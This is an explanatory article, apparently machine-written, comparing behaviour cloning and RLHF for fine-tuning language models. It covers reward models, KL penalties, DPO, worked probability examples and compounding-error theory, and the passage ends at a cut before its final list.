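# Behaviour cloning and RLHF: imitating human answers versus scoring the model's own

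## Two ways to fine-tune a language model

Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can both turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions. In behaviour cloning, people write example answers and the model learns to copy them. In RLHF, the model writes the answers, people pick the ones they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Chatbot developers usually apply behaviour cloning first and then some form of RLHF.

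### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The user's text is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the completion, or the answer when the prompt is a question. The probability of a whole completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model amounts to a rule that assigns a probability to each possible completion of a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of rule a policy.

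A language model is first trained only to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says this usually takes 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it produces likely continuations of documents, where a question often isn't followed by an answer. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that more questions, or a remark about the question's importance, are also plausible continuations.

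Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues generating text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training the same base model further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

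A user can get answers from a base model by opening the prompt with a few solved examples, but this takes some skill. To make a fair comparison with their base model GPT-3, two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening text. Most users will not do that. The alternative is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, so that the model answers without a specially written prompt.

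### One prompt through both pipelines

Both methods need labelers, people whom a developer pays to write example answers to prompts such as "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old" or to compare the model's answers.

For behaviour cloning, a labeler writes a good answer to a prompt, and the two together make a demonstration. For each token in the answer, the model receives the prompt and the labeler's words so far, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the labeler's actual next token more probable. Developers train the base model in the same way, on different text. The one notable change, which Lambert describes, is that they leave the prompt out of the scoring, so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict prompts. During this training, the model generates no answers of its own and receives no examples marked as bad. A single demonstration changes the model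 little, but after thousands of them it also answers prompts for which no labeler wrote anything. People who work on language models mostly call this method supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or instruction tuning.

RLHF normally begins with the model produced by that process, because a labeler can do little with answers that ramble like the base model's. The model writes two answers to the moon prompt. In the pair on Lambert's slides, one reads like an encyclopaedia entry on the Apollo program, and the other opens with "People built a special rocket to go to the moon." A labeler reads both and picks the second, without having to write an answer or give a mark out of ten. Asking for a comparison instead of a score has a practical advantage. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores,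 while comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks.

Labelers are far too slow to judge every answer the model writes during training. Ziegler and colleagues used about two million answers in each training run, but only thousands or tens of thousands of human comparisons. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the labelers would choose. The reward model is also a language model, but its last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the rejected one, and the gap between them gives the predicted odds. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that a labeler should prefer that answer about 73% of the time. Adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps.

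In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the early work) makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with new answers from the changed policy. Text generated by the current policy is called on-policy data, as opposed to a fixed dataset collected beforehand. The score covers the whole answer and arrives only at its end, so the algorithm gets no direct information about which tokens were good.

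The reward model has seen a limited number of comparisons and can be badly wrong about text unlike any in them, so the policy may drift towards odd answers that happen to score well. To limit this, developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and depends on the order in which one takes them. For a single answer, the penalty depends on how much more probable that answer has become than it was under the starting model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the penalty discourages the policy from settling on one narrow kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the sort of text on which the reward model trained. In one of the experiments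 by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only the style of a passage, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the passage coherent and on topic.

### Where the two methods came from

Both methods began outside language modelling. Behaviour cloning comes from robotics and control, where a program records what a human operator does in each situation and learns to do the same. A well-known early example is ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. It learned to steer a van from camera images paired with a human driver's steering.

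Lambert traces RLHF back to TAMER, in which people scored a software agent's actions as it went along, and to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short clips of agents playing Atari games. The same line of work also trained a simulated figure to do a backflip. Human feedback is useful for a task like this because most people can tell which of two attempts is better, even though hardly anyone could write down a formula for a good backflip.

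Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers read four continuations of a book passage and chose the most positive one or, in another experiment, the most vividly descriptive. With about 5,000 such choices, the tuned model produced text that people preferred to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarization was harder. After 60,000 choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

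Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization a year later with larger models, Reddit posts and 64,832 comparisons. Many of their changes concerned the labelers. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgements. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The labelers preferred the resulting summaries to the ones the Reddit users had written.

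The version that became standard is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) motivate it with the mismatch described above, that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages.

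1. Labelers wrote demonstrations, and GPT-3 learned to copy them. This set had about 13,000 training prompts.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This set had about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, so the number of comparisons was much larger.
3. The model from the first stage wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and PPO trained it against the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from that first-stage model. No labels went into this set at all.

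Most of the prompts were ones that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. Labelers had to write the earliest prompts themselves, because people rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. Any two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which limits how well any reward model could predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues note that the second and third stages can be repeated with new comparisons of the improved model's answers, though in practice most of their comparisons were of answers from models that had only copied demonstrations. OpenAI said at the launch of ChatGPT that it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

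### How developers combine them now

The order has stayed the same, but nearly everything else has grown or changed. Lambert divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a result with a known answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also distinguishes the last two by whether the score comes from a learned model or a program.

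Tülu 3, from 2024, shows how the scale of fine-tuning has changed. Its developers used around a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, around a million preference pairs, and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Most of the million examples came from other language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, so "copying human answers" is now often a loose description of the first stage. The comparisons also often come from language models. OLMo 3, a later model from the same institute, went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and then training with verifiable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the DPO pairs and a fixed heuristic supplied another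 125,000. Lambert remarks that much of the feedback in RLHF today comes from AI.

Some developers drop the learned reward when a program can check every answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for going straight from supervised fine-tuning to verifiable rewards, and adds that errors in a reward model could otherwise swamp the training signal. Developers still use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation suits a six-year-old. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA model, places RLHF after two stages of reinforcement learning on verifiable and software-engineering tasks, to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an RLHF stage in which an existing open reward model scored the policy's own answers, without new human comparisons.

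The newest recipes train several specialist models and combine them into one. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a separate model for each domain, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and merged them through on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers, as in RLHF, but learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to the tokens in those answers, which is closer to imitation. This step replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage at the end of DeepSeek's previous pipeline. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a similar design. For its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained one specialist, an "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data, so preferences reach the final model through that teacher.

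These recipes all come from developers who publish their methods. Lambert cautions that the companies behind the leading models have not released full details, though models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first in all these recipes, and a more expensive stage follows it. RLHF needs a second model, a supply of comparisons and an algorithm that can learn from one number per answer. In 2023 many companies doubted that the extra stage was worthwhile, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase. Lambert thinks the evidence has since firmly contradicted them. Their doubt was still reasonable, and Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, admitted to having shared it for some time. Copying good answers is simple and works well, and they are easier to get now that strong models can write them by the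 million.

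## What each training signal rewards and penalises

Behaviour cloning and RLHF both change the probabilities that the policy assigns to possible answers, but they follow different rules. A small invented example makes the rules easy to compare. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model has only four possible answers:

- "Canberra is the capital of Australia", which is the labeler's demonstration: probability 0.05
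- "The capital of Australia is Canberra", equally correct: 0.60
- "The capital of Australia is Sydney", wrong: 0.30
- "I don't know": 0.05

The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each answer. To turn logits into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so raising one logit takes probability away from all the other answers. A real model does this one token at a time, and its logits all depend on shared parameters. The example ignores both, which matters at a few points below.

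### Copying a fixed answer

Behaviour cloning maximises the logarithm of the demonstrated answer's probability, averaged over the dataset. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^*$ for the labeler's answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ assigns to an answer $y$. The objective and its gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the objective fastest) are

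$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right], \qquad \nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average.

The gradient for the demonstrated answer's logit is one minus that answer's probability, and the gradient for each other logit is minus that answer's probability. For the four answers, this gives +0.95, −0.60, −0.30 and −0.05. Behaviour cloning therefore lowers the logit of the other correct wording most, twice as strongly as that of "Sydney", because the reduction depends only on how likely the answer was, not on whether it is true.

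Adding these four numbers to the logits raises the probability of the demonstrated wording from 0.05 to 0.18 but lowers that of the other correct wording from 0.60 to 0.45, so the chance of a correct answer drops from 65% to 63%. The probability of "Sydney" even rises slightly, because its logit fell by less than the leading answer's. If training continues on this one demonstration, the model eventually answers correctly every time, always in the labeler's words.

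This arithmetic underlies what Goldberg calls the diversity argument for reinforcement learning, which is that people can say the same thing in many ways, yet copying penalises every wording except the one being copied. Goldberg finds the argument intuitive but isn't convinced by it, because supervised learning works very well in practice. The example also exaggerates the problem. In a real model the two correct sentences share parameters, so training that makes one more likely can also make the other more likely. Different labelers also choose different words. If 60% of them used one wording and 40% the other, the objective would be highest when the model used the two in the same proportions.

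### Scoring sampled answers

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward $r(x,y)$ of answers that the policy writes itself:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right], \qquad \nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The average reward for a prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. Only the probability depends on the model's parameters. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the average reward is the average, over answers sampled from the model, of the reward times the gradient of the log probability. This makes the method practical, because the algorithm can estimate the gradient from a handful of samples, without listing every possible answer or using any details of how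 the reward is computed.

The gradients for behaviour cloning and RLHF both contain the term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. Behaviour cloning computes this term on human answers and always multiplies it by 1, while RLHF computes it on the model's own answers and multiplies it by a number that depends on their score.

With a reward of 1 for either correct wording and 0 for the other two answers, the average reward is 0.65. The push on each logit is the answer's probability times (its reward − 0.65).

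| Answer | Starting probability | Push from copying | Push from reward | Probability after one copying step | Probability after one reward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated wording | 0.050 | +0.95 | +0.0175 | 0.178 | 0.047 |
| Other correct wording | 0.600 | −0.60 | +0.21 | 0.452 | 0.681 |
| "Sydney" | 0.300 | −0.30 | −0.195 | 0.305 | 0.227 |
| "I don't know" | 0.050 | −0.05 | −0.0325 | 0.065 | 0.045 |

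Developers choose the step size separately for each method, so only the signs and proportions within a column mean much. The reward step raises the chance of a correct answer from 65% to 73%, mostly by making the wording the model already used most even more likely. The demonstrated wording also earns full reward, but it loses a little probability because its logit rises less than that of the most-used wording.

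Reward maximisation makes high-scoring answers more likely, and their lead over other answers keeps growing over many training steps. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) argues that pure reward maximisation is a flawed objective for language models because it ends in distribution collapse, where the policy keeps almost none of its original variety.

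The table gives average pushes, but the algorithm estimates them from a few samples at a time, so its estimates are noisy. Lambert explains the usual remedy of subtracting a baseline from the reward, which reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. One version samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others. If three of four samples are correct and one is "Sydney", each correct sample gets +1/3 and "Sydney" gets −1. If all four are correct, every sample gets zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

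### From comparisons to a reward

The example took the reward as given. In RLHF the reward model has to learn it from comparisons, usually with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. The formula assumes that every answer has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a labeler choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength. Call the two strengths $s_i$ and $s_j$, and let each answer's score $r$ be the logarithm of its strength. Then

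$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the gap in scores, and its usual symbol is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$.

Suppose labelers choose a Canberra answer over "Sydney" nine times in ten, and over "I don't know" four times in five. If "Sydney" scores 0, the Canberra answer must score ln 9, about 2.20, and "I don't know" must score ln(9/4), about 0.81. These scores imply that labelers would choose "I don't know" over "Sydney" about 69% of the time, even though they never compared the two. Inferring preferences this way saves many comparisons, but it is still an assumption, because one score per answer can't represent circular preferences or two groups of labelers with opposite tastes. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

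Training fits the reward model's scores by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap $r_c - r_r$ equals the probability that the model assigned to the rejected answer being preferred. It is about 0.05 for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by three points, and about 0.95 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by three points.

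### Praise and blame

Behaviour cloning gives the model only examples of good answers, whereas a reward can also mark an answer as bad. Goldberg finds this argument, which comes from learning theory, a more convincing reason to use reinforcement learning. Someone who teaches only by demonstration controls everything the learner sees. A careless or hostile teacher can leave out important examples, and the learner may then settle on a wrong rule that fits the rest. If the learner can instead propose answers and ask whether they are right, even a hostile teacher can't hide the mistake, as long as the teacher replies truthfully. Goldberg thinks this is part of the reason for reinforcement learning, though his main argument is about questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

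RLHF trains a model on answers it wrote itself and penalises the bad ones. Rejection sampling does only the first. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best ones with the same objective as behaviour cloning. The fine-tuning data doesn't mark any answer as bad.

If the developer keeps every correct answer the model writes in the example, about 92% will have the common wording and 8% the demonstrated one. Training the model to copy this mixture pushes the four logits by +0.027, +0.323, −0.30 and −0.05, which is the reward push from the table divided by 0.65. The logit for "Sydney" falls even though no one marked it wrong, because probabilities must add up to one and the model is trained to copy only the correct answers. So with a right-or-wrong reward, the first step of training on the model's own correct answers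 moves the logits in the same direction as reinforcement learning. The two methods diverge if the developer keeps training on the same batch, or if rewards are graded and only the top answer is kept. On this arithmetic, much of the benefit that Goldberg describes comes from the model writing its own answers, and less from penalising wrong ones.

### Single tokens and whole answers

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Behaviour cloning therefore has a separate target at every position, and how strongly training raises the probability of the labeler's token depends on how unlikely that token was. This provides plentiful feedback but doesn't account for importance, so a wrong date and an unusual comma count the same if they were equally unlikely.

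In the basic form of RLHF, one number multiplies the gradients of all the tokens in an answer. If a 200-token answer about the moon landing contains one wrong year and gets a low score, training makes the other 199 tokens less likely too. The harmless tokens also occur in good answers, so their probabilities recover, but only over many samples. Researchers call this difficulty credit assignment, and Goldberg gives it as one reason why reinforcement learning is much harder than supervised training. PPO eases it with an additional model, the value function, which estimates after each token how much reward the answer is likely to earn. Another approach trains a reward model on labels for each reasoning step, so that the feedback arrives sooner.

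A score for the whole answer can directly reward qualities that don't belong to any particular token, such as keeping an explanation from being too long, while a target for each token can only reward them indirectly.

### Answers the model never writes

The push from a reward is multiplied by the answer's own probability. If that probability is one in a million, even a large reward barely changes it, and in practice the model never writes the answer, so nobody scores it. In behaviour cloning, the push on the demonstrated answer is one minus its probability, so it is strongest for the answers the model was least likely to give.

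Goldberg's example is a model that never writes "I don't know". It can't earn a reward for an answer it never gives, so he suggests teaching it to abstain on some questions by supervised training and then continuing with reinforcement learning. Even if the model writes "I don't know" with a probability of 0.05, ten samples will contain no instance of it about 60% of the time. This helps explain why developers do supervised fine-tuning first. It can make an answer likely enough to appear in the model's samples, and a reward can then make that answer more or less common.

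### Copying written as reinforcement learning

The two gradients are closer than they look. Imagine that the policy samples its own answers and earns a reward of 1 only when it happens to reproduce the labeler's answer word for word. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, point out that the copying gradient is a policy gradient with this reward, divided by the answer's own probability:

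$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. In the Canberra example, the policy writes the demonstrated wording once in 20 tries. Dividing by that probability, 0.05, multiplies the reward by 20, which exactly offsets the rarity. For an answer with a probability of one in a million, the multiplier is a million.

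Wu and colleagues attribute much of supervised fine-tuning's weakness on new problems to this inverse-probability multiplier, which makes training concentrate on text to which the model assigns low probability. Their fix, dynamic fine-tuning, is a one-line code change that multiplies the loss by the probability to cancel the multiplier.

In the four-answer example, the fix changes only the size of the step. The pushes become +0.0475, −0.03, −0.015 and −0.0025, in the same proportions as before, and the other correct wording still becomes less likely. But the fix does change how much each piece of text counts relative to the rest. Wu and colleagues apply the correction token by token, so the push on a demonstrated token with probability $p$ goes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. For a token at 0.5, this halves the push from 0.5 to 0.25. For a token at 0.01, it cuts the push from 0.99 to about 0.01,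 so the labeler's most surprising words have almost no effect on training. Weighting by the probability of the whole answer follows more directly from the formula, but it barely changed the model because the probability of a long answer is close to zero.

The correction produced large gains in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 worked problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The average accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6% with the corrected version. On olympiad problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 15.9% to 12.6% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 27.1% with the corrected version. In a coding experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the HumanEval programming problems fell from 62.2% to 54.9% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 67.7% with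 the correction.

Some of this may be sharpening, which means concentrating probability on tokens that were already likely. The maths tests favoured any method that does this, because they sampled answers at temperature 1.0, straight from the model's own probabilities.

The correction reduced accuracy on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while the corrected version lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that weighting by the model's own confidence reinforces answers to which it already gave high probability. An unfamiliar fact usually starts with a low probability, so the multiplier that does harm in mathematics also allows copying to teach something new.

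*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar rule by sampling. At each position in a demonstration, the method draws 256 candidate tokens from a slightly flattened version of the model's probabilities. A candidate that matches the labeler's token gets a reward of 1, and any other candidate gets −0.1. The share of matches is on average close to the token's probability, so the positive rewards nearly reproduce the correction by Wu and colleagues, while the negative rewards also penalise the other sampled tokens. If the labeler's token never comes up in the 256 draws, it gets no reward, so the exploration limit applies here too.

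With 5,000 maths problems as training data, Ming and colleagues' method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.2 to 2.9 points of average maths accuracy on four base models and by 8.6 points on a fifth. They take this as strong evidence that the gain comes from using the model's own text. But their method also changes the weighting and adds a penalty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sampling. The model also samples only the next token at each position, after reading the labeler's words up to that point.

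### Two directions of matching

KL divergence gives another way to see the difference between copying and reinforcement learning. The divergence from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ averages over answers drawn from $P$, so the order of the two distributions matters. Suppose the policy should match a target distribution. Forward KL, from the target to the policy, averages over the target's answers and is large when the policy gives little probability to answers the target often produces. Reverse KL, from the policy to the target, averages over the policy's answers and is large when the policy often writes answers the target rarely produces.

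Suppose the target gives probability 0.49 to each of the two correct wordings and 0.01 each to "Sydney" and "I don't know". A narrow policy gives 0.97 to one correct wording and 0.01 to each of the other answers. A loose policy gives 0.30 to each correct wording, 0.30 to "Sydney" and 0.10 to "I don't know". Forward KL is lower for the loose policy (0.42 versus 1.57), so minimising it favours that policy, even though it fails to give the right answer 40% of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy (0.62 versus 0.96), so minimising it favours the policy that is right 98% of the time but gives one of the correct wordings only 1% of the time.

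Copying minimises forward KL from the labelers' answers to the policy. The two quantities differ only by a constant that depends on the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, and Lambert derives the target from the RLHF objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of this stage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises it is

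$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising the penalised reward is the same thing as reducing the reverse KL from the policy to this target.

With a reward of 1 or 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by about 7.4 and then rescales all four probabilities, which become 0.072, 0.860, 0.058 and 0.010. The model is then right 93% of the time. The two correct wordings keep their original ratio of 1 to 12, so the model avoids the collapse caused by pure reward maximisation. A smaller $\beta$ would make wrong answers even less likely and keep the same ratio.

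Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. In the example, the evidence multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4, from about 1.9 to 1 to about 13.7 to 1. On this view, the penalty is part of the goal, and reinforcement learning is one of several ways to reach it. The exploration limit also follows from the formula, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero under any reward.

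### Between copying and RLHF

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from solving the target formula for the reward. The reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that contains $Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible answer, but Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and there the term cancels. The policy can therefore take the reward model's place in the comparison loss:

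$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Its gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer $y_c$ and lowers that of the rejected answer $y_r$, with more weight on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. If a labeler chose the demonstrated wording over "Sydney", the four logits move in proportion to +1, 0, −1 and 0. The logit of the other correct wording, which copying pushed down hardest, stays the same, and its probability rises as that of "Sydney" falls.

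DPO thus penalises rejected answers, but it trains on a fixed set of pairs that other models, or earlier versions of the same model, may have written. Another weakness is that its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer's probability fell from 0.05 to 0.04 and the rejected one's from 0.30 to 0.10, the loss would improve, and 0.21 of probability would go to answers that no labeller compared. This can't happen when each answer has its own logit, but in a real model the answers share parameters, and Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall. The practical effect is unclear, though he names this drop as one possible reason methods that sample fresh answers can do better.

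SimPO (simple preference optimization) is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model. It also averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of adding them up, so that length alone doesn't change the answer's score.

The methods differ in whether a human or the model wrote the text, and in whether the training signal penalises bad answers. Lambert takes these two factors from research on forgetting, which varied them separately.

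| | Praise only | Praise and blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed text** | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | DPO, SimPO |
| **The model's own current text** | Rejection sampling | RLHF with PPO or a similar algorithm |

Some methods fall between categories. Rejection sampling becomes more like the top row as training on one batch continues, because the model changes while the text stays the same. Online versions of DPO become less like it because they sample new pairs from the current model. Tülu 3's preference pairs included some of the model's own answers. For OLMo 3, the chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, on the theory that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than where the answers came from. Lambert finds DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning in the published comparisons. Many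 developers use it anyway because it is simpler, and he thinks data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

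## Errors that build on the model's own earlier words

In behaviour cloning, the model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the labeler's answer so far. In use, it continues an answer that it wrote itself. Suppose it begins an answer about the moon landing with "In 1959". Labelers rarely make that mistake, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to continue from it. The next token is then more likely to be wrong too, which takes the answer even further from the training data. Researchers call the mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and the build-up of mistakes compounding error.

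RLHF avoids the mismatch because the model trains on answers it wrote itself. How much this helps depends on how badly errors compound in a cloned model, and theorists have changed their minds about that since 2010.

### How bad it can get

The classic result is in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Suppose a task lasts T steps (the horizon), and a learner picks a wrong action with probability ε per step while it is in situations from the expert's demonstrations. For a language model, the horizon is the length of the answer in tokens. A mistake can happen at any step and spoil the steps that follow, so the learner's total shortfall against the expert can grow as εT². If the learner recovered straight after each mistake, the shortfall would grow only as εT.

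Take a 200-token answer and an error rate of 0.001. A model that always recovers at once writes an average of 0.2 bad tokens per answer. If the model never recovers, token number t is good only when none of the first t tokens was an error, so the expected number of bad tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon} \approx 18.8.$$

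This average is a bit misleading, because 82% of the answers contain no error at all and the other 18% contain about 104 bad tokens each. Longer answers fare much worse:

| Answer length | Answers with no error | Bad tokens, instant recovery | Bad tokens, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 0.2 | 19 |
| 400 | 67% | 0.4 | 71 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 2 | 1,136 |

The bound εT² gives 40 for the 200-token answer, about twice the true figure, because it treats every mistake as affecting all 200 tokens, even one near the end.

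A real language model falls between these extremes. It may correct the wrong year, or it may write three more sentences that fit 1959.

### Correcting the learner on its own ground

If the trouble is that the learner never sees its own mistakes during training, an obvious remedy is to show them to the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

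1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to copy the recorded actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
3. For every situation the learner got into, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the data so far, old and new, and the process returns to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor learner gets into situations that a better one will never encounter. After enough rounds, the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

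DAgger's guarantee limits the extra cost to about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can repair the damage within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. The error rate ε is also measured on situations that the learner itself produces, where a low rate may be harder to achieve than on the expert's situations, which are used for cloning.

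Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human driver as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It beat the earlier methods on both. But using it to train a language model would be laborious, because a labeler would have to read the model's unfinished answer and supply the next word at every position, hundreds of times per answer.

### The case that cloning is good enough

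For over a decade the εT² result was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too pessimistic for the version that language model developers use, which maximises the log-probability of the demonstrations (minimises the "log loss"). With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward that the learner loses compared with the expert is at most

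$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where R is the largest total reward an answer can earn and |Π| is the number of different policies the model could represent. The horizon T doesn't appear anywhere.

The main step in the proof is to consider the first token where the learner and the expert disagree. Up to that point they have written the same text, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the answer is the same whether the expert or the learner is writing. A disagreement can lower the score by at most R. In the 200-token example, the chance of a disagreement is 18%. If graders mark each answer right or wrong, the model therefore loses at most 0.18 of a mark per answer on average, even if it never recovers from a mistake.

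At the same error rate per token, that 18% becomes 33% for a 400-token answer, yet the guarantee from Foster and colleagues doesn't weaken as answers get longer. The results differ because Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per token as given, while Foster and colleagues ask how low training will push it. The log loss adds up over all the tokens of a demonstration, so minimising it fits the probability of the whole answer. The resulting guarantee covers the chance of any disagreement in the whole answer. If errors are independent, keeping that chance at 18% while doubling the length means halving the error rate per token.

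The result depends on several conditions:

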